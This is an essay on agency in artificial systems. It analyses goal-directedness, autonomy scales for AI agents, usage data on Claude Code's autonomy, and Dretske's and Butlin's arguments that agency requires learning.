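# Autonomy, efficacy and planning as dimensions of agency in artificial systems

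## What agency is, and why it might come in degrees

Agency is the capacity to act. A rock rolling down a hill and a hiker walking down it both move, but only the hiker does something, and philosophers of action have spent decades trying to explain the difference. In a very broad sense, anything that changes something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal. The narrower sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats as the usual one, covers only intentional actions.

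Computer scientists use the word more freely. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium about philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), describes a tension between the two uses, because AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has experiences or bears moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act without explaining how that is possible.

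Nearly everyone agrees that agents pursue goals. Philosophers and cognitive scientists often add three other properties: autonomy (acting without outside intervention), efficacy (affecting the world directly) and planning (taking later outcomes into account when acting). *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats all three as matters of degree and uses them to compare AI systems with animals and with one another.

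### Acting for reasons

The modern discussion starts with Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies, "I did not know I was doing that." Her main example is a man pumping water into a house's supply to poison the people inside. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the supply and poisoning the household, and each later description gives the intention behind the earlier ones. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question one person can ask another.

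Donald Davidson instead focused on the person's mental states. In a 1963 essay that opens Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*, he argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing urge) toward actions of some kind, and believes that the action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing that can be described in several ways, and his reason explains it under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler".

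Davidson added that the reason must cause the action. A guest may have a good reason to leave a party, such as boredom, yet leave only because the fire alarm went off. The boredom would have justified leaving, but it does not explain why the guest left. Davidson thought that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. He later showed that even a causal link is not enough, using the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose.

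This work led to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of agency, which holds that an agent is something capable of intentional action, and that intentional action is closely tied to acting for reasons. The standard theory also explains intentional action, as behaviour that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. These are usually understood as mental representations, which are states with content that the agent can combine with others in reasoning.

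That is a demanding requirement. A bacterium swims away from a harmful chemical, but few people would say it has a belief about the chemical. The requirement also tends to exclude infants, and Davidson accepted this. According to PhilArchive's summary, his 1982 paper *Rational Animals* denies that either a week-old infant or a snail is a rational creature, though the infant will probably become one. He thought that having beliefs and desires required language. Whether a machine qualifies depends on an unsettled dispute about what mental states are. A philosopher who requires internal states with the right sort of content will want proof that a program has them, and there is no agreement on what would count as proof.

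A defender of the standard theory can reply that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. The reply seems sound, but the simpler kinds still need a description. In 2009, the cognitive scientist Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues offered one account, which counts a bacterium as a minimal agent because it is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them to stay in existence. They also required a metabolism, which excluded every artificial system.

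### Goals and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a more permissive account. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent: one works out what it ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent who assumes that the computer "wants" to keep its rook can rule out most of its legal moves without reading its code.

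Dennett held that if this strategy reliably yields many predictions about a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires. He raised the objection that a lectern would then count as having them, because we could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that attributing these beliefs to the lectern yields no prediction we did not already have.

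He also thought that the patterns we describe as goals exist whether or not anyone adopts the stance that reveals them. If Martians could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone, they would still miss such a pattern unless they saw that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

Dung bases his minimum condition for agency on this idea. A system has minimal goal-directedness when it aims for certain states of itself or its surroundings in many different situations and maintains them despite disturbance. "Aims for" means only that ascribing the goal helps someone predict, understand or control what the system does. A table doesn't meet the condition, because it has no behavior for a goal to explain. A pocket calculator does something, but it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state, and ascribing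 to it the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing to a plain description of how it works. Bacteria meet the condition because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli in a way that tends to keep them intact. A chess program also meets it, because an observer can sometimes make better sense of its moves by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen.

One can often test for such a goal by changing what an action leads to. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency using the mathematics of cause and effect, imagine that Mr Jones waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If green grass is his goal, he will water less when his lawn is replaced with a variety that needs little water, whereas a sprinkler on a timer would water as much as before.

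### Four terms from machine learning

Most current AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to improve the system's outputs by some measure. That measure differs between kinds of training, which affects how natural it is to ascribe goals to the trained system.

In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers attached, such as images of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. Training adjusts the system's parameters until its answers match the labels, and the engineers then test it on new images. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that people do not typically consider such classifiers agents, since they only predict and categorise.

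In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions in some environment, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so as to collect more of it, without being given a list of right answers. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. Such a system is normally trained to maximize the total reward over a whole run, so it can learn to make moves that bring no immediate gain, such as giving up a piece, when they tend to lead to a win later.

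A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. To write, it produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further, some of it by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself, the finished model responds to a text prompt with more text.

Dung says that the best way to predict what a large language model will do is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. It is hard to see why this should succeed when ascribing a goal to the calculator fails. Like the calculator, an unassisted model takes an input, returns an output and stops, and it does not obviously seek out or maintain a state of accurate prediction. The model's greater complexity may make the ascription more useful to an observer, but usefulness is only part of Dung's definition.

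The case changes when engineers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of permitted commands, reads the reply, carries out any commands in it (such as running a program or searching the web), adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit. The same model can answer a single question with one scaffold and work through a long series of steps, correcting its errors, with another, so any judgement about its agency has to specify the scaffold.

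### What goals leave out

Very different things can be goal-directed in the minimal sense. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature when somebody opens a window. A cat finds its way to food by whatever route is open. A corporation maintains its profits through changes of staff, suppliers and law. Including corporations is not unusual, since MacDermott and colleagues list football teams and governments among goal-directed agents, and Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

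*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that an explanation by goals should unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and we can group these episodes by its desire for food but not by their chemistry. The thermostat does one thing through one mechanism, so an engineer who knows the mechanism can explain its behaviour just as well without saying that it wants anything. This is a good reason to treat the thermostat as a marginal case. However, the condition does not distinguish the cat from the corporation, which are very different as agents. Dung therefore regards an account of agency as uninformative if it mentions only the pursuit of goals.

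Autonomy, efficacy and planning are three things that agency may involve beyond pursuing a goal. Autonomy means that an agent initiates its own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces this idea to Aristotle, who characterised behaviour as movement with its source in the thing that moves. Efficacy concerns the effects of that behaviour, since a system may pursue a goal and still change nothing unless someone else carries out its suggestions. Planning means doing one thing now because it makes something else possible later.

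The thermostat, the corporation and the cat differ in autonomy, efficacy and planning. The thermostat turns on the boiler when nobody is home and warms the room without help, but someone had to choose the temperature, and it doesn't plan. The corporation may plan a factory ten years ahead, but it can build the factory only through people, and authors disagree about whether the effects of those people's actions count as the corporation's own. The cat jumps off the windowsill unprompted and knocks over a vase, and any planning it does covers a much shorter period than the corporation's.

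Deciding whether something is an agent requires a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) offer a model of agents for this purpose in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. Dung's objection to a yes-or-no answer is strongest against accounts on which only humans qualify or almost everything does, because such accounts cannot describe how a bacterium, a cat and a chess program differ. A threshold between these extremes would sort things more usefully, but it would still treat everything above it alike.

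Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests that belief comes in degrees. He imagines giving the device an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another task, such as regulating the speed of a train. It also becomes more reasonable to say that the device's internal states are about heat and about this particular room, though no single addition turns it from a mechanism into a believer.

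A single scale of agency may still be too simple. MacDermott and colleagues plausibly rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, then compare a human with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than people pursue theirs, but has far fewer options to choose from, so which of them is more of an agent seems to depend on the respect in which they are compared. Chai and Railton respond to the same difficulty by representing each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions.

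Even if agency comes in degrees, there is still a yes-or-no question about whether a system is an agent at all. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It initiates its own movements and pushes objects around, but he does not count it as an agent because it has no goals. His scales therefore have a minimum threshold. He also assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that ruled them out could not describe how AI systems differ from one another. This reason will not satisfy Wong, since a comparison can be useful without showing that the systems really act. A reader who shares that doubt can still take the ratings as descriptions of how systems behave.

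## Autonomy as acting without outside intervention

A system is autonomous, in the sense of being independent, to the extent that it starts and continues its activity without anyone deliberately intervening. Dung's minimum condition for autonomy is that a system can set itself in motion. A television doesn't meet this condition because it does nothing until someone switches it on. He argues that ChatGPT doesn't either, because it produces nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters do meet it, because they act without being prompted. Dung also requires learning for a high degree of autonomy, but that requirement concerns where behaviour comes from, not who triggers it.

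He thinks an observer can usually judge a system's independence by watching how much it relies on others to start acting. But the observer must first decide what counts as starting. Somebody launched the video game, and somebody switched on the servers that run ChatGPT. If launching the game does not count against its characters, the test must concern what a system does once it is running. Yet ChatGPT's servers are also running while they wait for a prompt. The clearest difference is how much activity follows each intervention. One launch produces hours of behaviour from the game characters, while one prompt produces one reply from the chatbot. This is a difference of degree, so a chatbot that worked for a week on a single prompt would be much closer to the game characters.

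### A chatbot on a timer

Suppose an engineer gives a chatbot a scaffold that lets it read and send email. She writes a program that sends it the same prompt every minute, telling it to check her inbox and answer anything urgent, and goes on holiday. The chatbot answers messages all week without anyone prompting it. Has she built something that starts itself?

Arrangements like this probably exist already. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' software carried out using Claude, the company's language model. One group consisted of "heartbeat checks", in which the software monitors whether a computer system is still working. Engineers normally run such checks on a schedule. Claude also rated the actions for autonomy and gave this group an average of 8.0 out of 10, among the highest scores in the study.

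The definition seems to favour saying that the chatbot and timer together start themselves. The timer has no intentions, so nobody is intervening when it fires, and it is as much a part of the system as the scaffold is. Animals also have internal clocks that help wake them, and it would be odd to count an animal's clock as part of the animal but exclude the timer from the system just because an engineer can unplug it.

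One could object that the engineer did intervene, only earlier. She chose the interval and wrote the prompt, so every run follows instructions she gave in advance. If a timer is enough for autonomy, then connecting a television to a timer switch makes it autonomous. Dung can reject the television example because, on his account, a system without goals has no autonomy to rate. But this does not rule out the thermostat, which has a very simple goal and turns on the boiler by itself.

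The chatbot combined with a timer passes the test as he states it, while the chatbot alone still fails. This result is acceptable if passing means only that a system no longer needs anyone to prompt it to act. That is a weak condition, since a thermostat also meets it.

Animals raise the same problem, since they often act because something rouses them. A cat asleep on the sofa wakes when its owner opens a tin, and it wakes in the same way whether or not she meant the noise as a call. Likewise, if a falling book hit the Enter key on a half-written message, a chatbot would give the same reply as if someone had pressed it deliberately. The distinction between a noise and an instruction therefore concerns how the cat or the chatbot depends on other people, and doesn't reveal a difference in how they work.

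A more promising difference is that the cat's response depends on its own condition. A hungry cat comes running, while a full one may stay asleep. Even in a silent house, the hungry cat will eventually get up and look for food. The chatbot replies to every prompt and would do nothing without one. Adding the timer doesn't change this, because it fires every minute whether the inbox is full or empty.

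The engineer could narrow the gap by letting the model set the timer. At the end of each run, it would specify when to run again and what to look for, so that it checked more often when an important reply was due. It would then act when its goal required it to, much as the cat does. So the difference between the animal and the machine looks like one of degree, in how far a system's own state controls when it acts.

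### Levels adapted from self-driving cars

Systems that can start themselves may differ in how much supervision they need afterwards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The control usually comes from a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts, though another AI system can also play that role. The paper grades autonomy on six levels, adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

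| Level | Self-driving cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything. | A.0, no autonomy: the system can act only as the principal dictates. |
| 1 | A single automated system assists the driver. | A.1, restricted: the system carries out one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest. |
| 2 | Several automated functions work together, but the driver stays engaged. | A.2, partial: the system carries out a range of tasks, but the principal stays engaged and ready to take over. |
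| 3 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. | A.3, intermediate: the system does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. |
| 4 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver need not intervene. | A.4, high: the system does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them. |
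| 5 | The car does all the driving in all conditions. | A.5, full: the system does all tasks without oversight or control. |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the autonomy of four systems. ChatGPT-3.5, with no tools, gets A.2 because it composes answers and solves problems by itself, although people must give it tasks and check its answers. AlphaGo gets A.3 because it chooses its moves without oversight but relies on people to start and end games and to deal with technical faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools also gets A.3 because it carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 because it drives without human control, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. None of the four gets A.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think developers should not aim for that level unless the system is contained, aligned and limited in what it can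 do.

These ratings show that the scale gives little weight to whether a system acts without prompting. ChatGPT has no autonomy by Dung's test, yet it is two levels above the bottom of the scale. AlphaGo is higher still, although someone has to start every game. The two accounts are compatible because Dung's test concerns who sets a system off, while the scale concerns who supervises it. But they can rank systems differently. A simple game character that never needs prompting passes Dung's test, while a very capable research assistant that waits for questions does not.

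The scale is also harder to apply to AI agents than to cars. "All the driving" is a fairly definite set of tasks, but the meaning of "most tasks" depends on which tasks are counted. If AlphaGo's tasks are choosing moves in Go, it does all of them alone, and A.4 looks like the better rating. If they also include running a tournament, it does only a few of them. Two people who listed different tasks for the same system could therefore reasonably disagree about its rating on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

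### Levels defined by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They assess this by what is left for the user to do rather than by counting tasks, and they describe five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, helping with a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

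At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, offers to complete her lines of code and summarises documents when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the tasks. She might have the agent read and summarise reports while she analyses the data, and she can take over the agent's tasks at any time.

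The agent takes the lead at level 3, where the user is a consultant. It asks her which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. She can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential. When choosing the format of a report, for example, a level 3 agent might ask her what she wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

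At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns her original request into a finished report and works around any obstacles. She can read its activity log and switch the agent off, but cannot give it further input.

Even at level 5, someone else starts the agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and the user can be another AI system. They therefore have no level for a system that begins work unasked. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. On their view, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

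### One coding agent on both scales

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in the software behind its website. The agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it edit files and run programs. The company tries three arrangements, keeping the model and tools the same. The table gives the level that seems to fit each arrangement best.

| Arrangement | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
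|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before every edit and command. | A.2 | Level 2 |
| The agent works alone but asks before changing the live website. | A.3 | Level 4 |
| The agent works overnight on a copy of the software, and the user can only read the log or shut it down. | A.4 | Level 5 |

When the agent asks before every edit, the user is involved in each step and can edit the same files herself. This makes her more of a collaborator than a level 4 approver, whose agent would ask only about blockers and consequential actions. She is also engaged and ready to take over, as A.2 requires. In the overnight arrangement, A.4 fits better than A.5 because the agent works unsupervised only in special circumstances, inside a copy where its mistakes cannot reach customers.

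The agent is equally capable in all three arrangements. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' levels, which describe how developers set an agent up. It is harder to reconcile with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, most of which describe what a system can do. If A.4 means that an agent can work alone in certain circumstances, then this one was at A.4 in all three arrangements, even when it was asking permission to correct a spelling mistake. But A.2 is defined partly by what the principal must do, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a change in deployment can change a system's ratings. Their scale seems to combine what a system can do with what people let it do.

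### Granted, sustainable and exercised autonomy

Autonomy in this sense covers three separate quantities. Granted autonomy is how much an agent's permissions and interface allow it to do without asking. Sustainable autonomy is how much it could do without help and still succeed. Exercised autonomy is how much it actually does without help when people use it.

The autonomy an agent is granted can be lower or higher than the autonomy it can sustain. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have a lot if its tasks are simple and well defined. Many companies will mainly want to know what they have permitted their agents to do. IT-Online's *Uniform governance across AI agents will lead to their failure* (2026) describes a four-level scale from the consultancy Gartner that grades agents by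 these permissions, from those that can only read data to those that act within set limits without prior approval.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or a different environment would require a new certificate. The certificate would record how much autonomy an agent has been granted, but it could give a false sense of security. In their example, a level 5 agent can earn money unaided, while a level 4 agent needs a user's approval to do so. If the approval takes one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

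They also suggest measuring how much help an agent needs through what they call an assisted evaluation. The evaluators choose a success rate and first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches that rate, it is at level 5. If not, they run it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also answer its requests for advice, and so on, increasing the user's involvement until the agent reaches the rate. The agent's level is determined by the least involvement it needs to do so.

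The result depends on the success rate that the evaluators choose, since an agent that needs no help to succeed half the time may need a lot of help to succeed nine times in ten. An agent that must wait for permission would stall in the first round even if it could have finished the task, and so would get a lower level. The procedure can therefore measure sustainable autonomy only if the evaluators first remove any requirement to ask permission. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as a sketch and report no results from using it.

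### Autonomy in actual use

The best available evidence on exercised autonomy comes from two studies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code is easier to study than software that customers build around Claude, because Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish but can see only individual actions in the customers' software.

Anthropic's study from February 2026 measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, possibly because the number of users had doubled and because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

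Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner without being any less independent. Anthropic therefore also looked at how people supervised Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let it approve its own. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

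More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped checking every step and instead watched for trouble. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning, which could explain some of the difference. Approvals alone are a poor guide to autonomy, because someone who approves nothing in advance but interrupts frequently may be supervising the agent more closely than someone who clicks "yes" without reading.

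The agent also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of the sampled stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The study did not establish whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In comparison, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. But a model may finish a five-hour human task much faster than a person would, so these figures cannot show how much more autonomy models could handle. Anthropic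 also warns that the two are not directly comparable.

The longest turns lengthened steadily between releases of new models. If only the models' abilities mattered, one would expect jumps when new models came out. The steady growth suggests that people had not been using all the autonomy that existing models could sustain, though product improvements and more ambitious projects could also have contributed. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures are consistent with people granting more autonomy and the agent being able to sustain more, but they do not separate the two changes.

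Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were choices about what to do and when the work was finished, and execution decisions were choices about which files to change or what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

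Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred. The number rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and fell to about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. It also depended on how well the user understood the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. The same product therefore acts with more or less autonomy depending on who is using it, which a rating of the software alone would not show.

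Both studies cover one company's models, and the sessions they followed were mostly software work, where people can check results by running the code. Both also rely on language models to classify much of what happened. For customers' own software, the February study found that a person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, but manual checks showed that Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. The June study left out sessions in which no person was interacting with the agent, although these are a substantial share of the agent's use. Its averages therefore don't cover agents that work like the engineer's chatbot, which answers email on a timer while she is on holiday.

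## Autonomy as behaviour that originates in the system

Two robot lawnmowers can be equally independent and still differ in how much of their behaviour originates in them. Suppose both mow each morning without help. The first follows a route programmed by its maker. The second started with no map and learned a route over several weeks by bumping into things. When the owner digs a new flower bed, the first mower drives straight through it, while the second hits the edging and changes its route.

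This second sense of autonomy concerns where behaviour comes from. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own observations and learning. Observation alone is not enough, because a thermostat responds to the temperature it senses, but an engineer decided how.

Dung adopts this criterion for his higher level of autonomy. He reasons that if many of a system's dispositions are innate, its designer still controls much of what it does. A system can have some innate knowledge and still be highly autonomous, as long as it can learn enough to develop behaviours and goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. He thinks cats qualify because their behaviour is not stereotyped and they acquire new preferences during their lives.

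Dung adds learning to the requirement that a system can start itself, so a system that cannot start itself has no autonomy on his scale, however much it has learned. But the two properties seem to be independent. An unassisted language model learned nearly everything it can do but does nothing until prompted, while the first mower starts itself every day without having learned anything. Rating self-starting and learning separately would therefore describe such systems better than a single rating.

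### Dretske's argument

In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999) and several earlier works, the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that agency itself requires learning. His argument addresses a puzzle that Ludwig (1993) illustrates in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* with the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. Presumably, events in his nerves and muscles explain why his arm moved, so what is left for his reason for raising it to explain?

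Dretske starts from the premise that an agent's thoughts must control its behaviour. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes his summary: "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske adds that a thought must have its effect because of what it is about. Suppose someone wraps a note reading "Fire!" around a stone and throws it through a window. The note's meaning does nothing to break the glass. In the same way, an internal state with content could cause a movement without that content making any difference.

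On Dretske's account, content starts with correlation. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, finds the red pellets palatable, and forms a connection between that state and pecking, so that the state then makes it peck.

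The bird formed this connection partly because the state occurred when red pellets were present. If the state had occurred with grey stones instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird would not have formed the connection. So the state's relation to red pellets, which gives it its content, also helps explain why it has its effect. Dretske concludes that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and that this thought governs its behaviour. This suggests an answer to the puzzle about the arm. Nerves and muscles explain how an internal state produces a movement, while learning explains why that state came to produce that movement.

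A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with temperature, and the state turns on the heating. But an engineer connected the state to the heating because she knew about the correlation. Dretske's other contrast is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objects that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. The bird, by contrast, would presumably stop pecking if the red pellets started to taste foul.

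Dennett asked why the connection has to be learned when evolution or a designer could make it. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to reply that thermostats and plants would then be agents, and this reply does little more than repeat the verdict that needs explaining. A better reply is that learning happens to the individual. The bird's own past explains why it pecks at red things, whereas the gilia changes colour because of what happened to its ancestors. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that the bird's behaviour originates in the bird, but it doesn't show that a bird that hatched with the same connection would not be acting when it pecked.

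Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply from the same year, questions the premise that intelligence must be learned. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a new state that represents something and an existing state coming to represent something. An engineer could build a robot bird with a red-detector already connected to its beak. The detector might represent nothing in the factory but come to represent pellets once the robot was among them, as the engineer had predicted. It is hard to say what sort of contact with the world would bring this about, because a thermostat may have been in contact with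 the same room for years.

### Learning from consequences

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks it also admits systems that aren't agents. His example is AlexNet, a program that learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Supervised learning adjusted its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until pictures of pandas produced a pattern of activity that raised the probability AlexNet gave to "panda". Training preserved this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets every condition that the bird met. Yet it doesn't seem to be an agent. It has a function, but things that aren't agents, such as hearts, have functions too.

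He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a reinforcement learning system that reached human-level performance on Atari games. DQN received the screen pixels and the game score, and chose from the commands available to a human player. Its commands affected the screens it received next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture has no effect on which picture follows. To play well, DQN had to learn to use these effects.

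It did so by estimating a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is the total reward to expect after taking that action. After every action, it moved its estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the action just taken, R is the reward it brought, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

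In a simple game, the player can take either a coin worth one point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth ten. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, each update closes the whole gap. In the first game, the system happens to take the key and open the chest. Its estimate for opening the chest rises to 10, but its estimate for taking the key stays at zero, because the key brought no points and the estimate for the chest was still zero when the key was taken. In the next game, the system takes the key again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for the key rises to 9. Taking the coin is worth only 1, so the system will now favour the key, even though the key itself earns nothing.

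Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. The process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an outcome has because it makes a later desired outcome attainable.

| System | Does it learn? | Do its outputs exploit their effects on later inputs? | Is it an agent, for Butlin? |
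|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot that follows an efficient route through a maze, supplied by its programmer | No | Yes | No |
| A program that computes the best actions from a model its programmer supplied | No | Yes | No |
| A program that learns which of several gambling machines pays best | Yes | No, because playing does not change the situation | Not generally |

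Learning systems also differ in how much they must work out for themselves. AlexNet's trainers supplied the right answer for every picture, while DQN's designers supplied a score and left the system to find the commands that raised it.

Suppose an engineer records DQN's choices and uses supervised learning to train a second system to copy them. The two systems now press the same buttons in the same situations. Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because the copy learned from being given the right answers and not from the consequences of pressing the buttons. He accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would likewise not be an agent at first, because it has no history.

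These verdicts are hard to accept as claims about agency in general. If two systems do exactly the same things, and a player could predict both equally well by ascribing the same goals to them, it seems odd to say that only one of them acts. The verdicts are much more plausible as claims about where behaviour originates, because the copy took its strategy from DQN, much as a student might memorise another student's answers. Butlin's account therefore seems better suited to rating how far a system's behaviour is its own than to deciding whether the system is an agent.

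Butlin argues that a language model is not an agent if it has learned only to predict the next word. In training, such a model always continues text that someone else has written, and its predictions never affect what comes next. When it generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it could in principle choose words for what they make possible later. Butlin says it could learn to do this only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

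Developers can train a language model further by reinforcement learning, letting it write a whole reply and then scoring it. Each word then affects the text that the model continues, and the score applies to the whole sequence. If they train it on tasks with tools, its commands also affect the files and search results it later reads. By Butlin's standard, a model trained this way has a much better claim to be an agent than one that has only learned to predict text.

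### Instinct, fixed weights and conversations

A young spider can spin a web without having seen one. Before Darwin, people took such abilities as evidence that God had designed animals. Browne calls instinct, on this view, "intelligence by proxy" (*Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*). Natural selection removed the need for a designer, but the spider still did not learn to spin.

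On Dretske's account, spinning a web is therefore not an action, but avoiding a foul-tasting insect is one if the spider has learned to do it. This is a strange result, because spinning is the more elaborate behaviour and, though it is innate, the spider fits each web to the gap where it builds. A graded account handles the case better, since on that account spinning can score low for originating in the spider and the spider still counts as having made the web.

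Trained AI systems raise the opposite problem, because engineers often train a system until it performs well enough and then fix its weights, which ends its learning. Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by how they come about. On his view, a system gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of its outputs, and it remains one after learning ends. If an agent were instead defined as something with the capacity to learn in the right way, a new system would be an agent before it had learned anything, and would stop being one when engineers fixed its weights.

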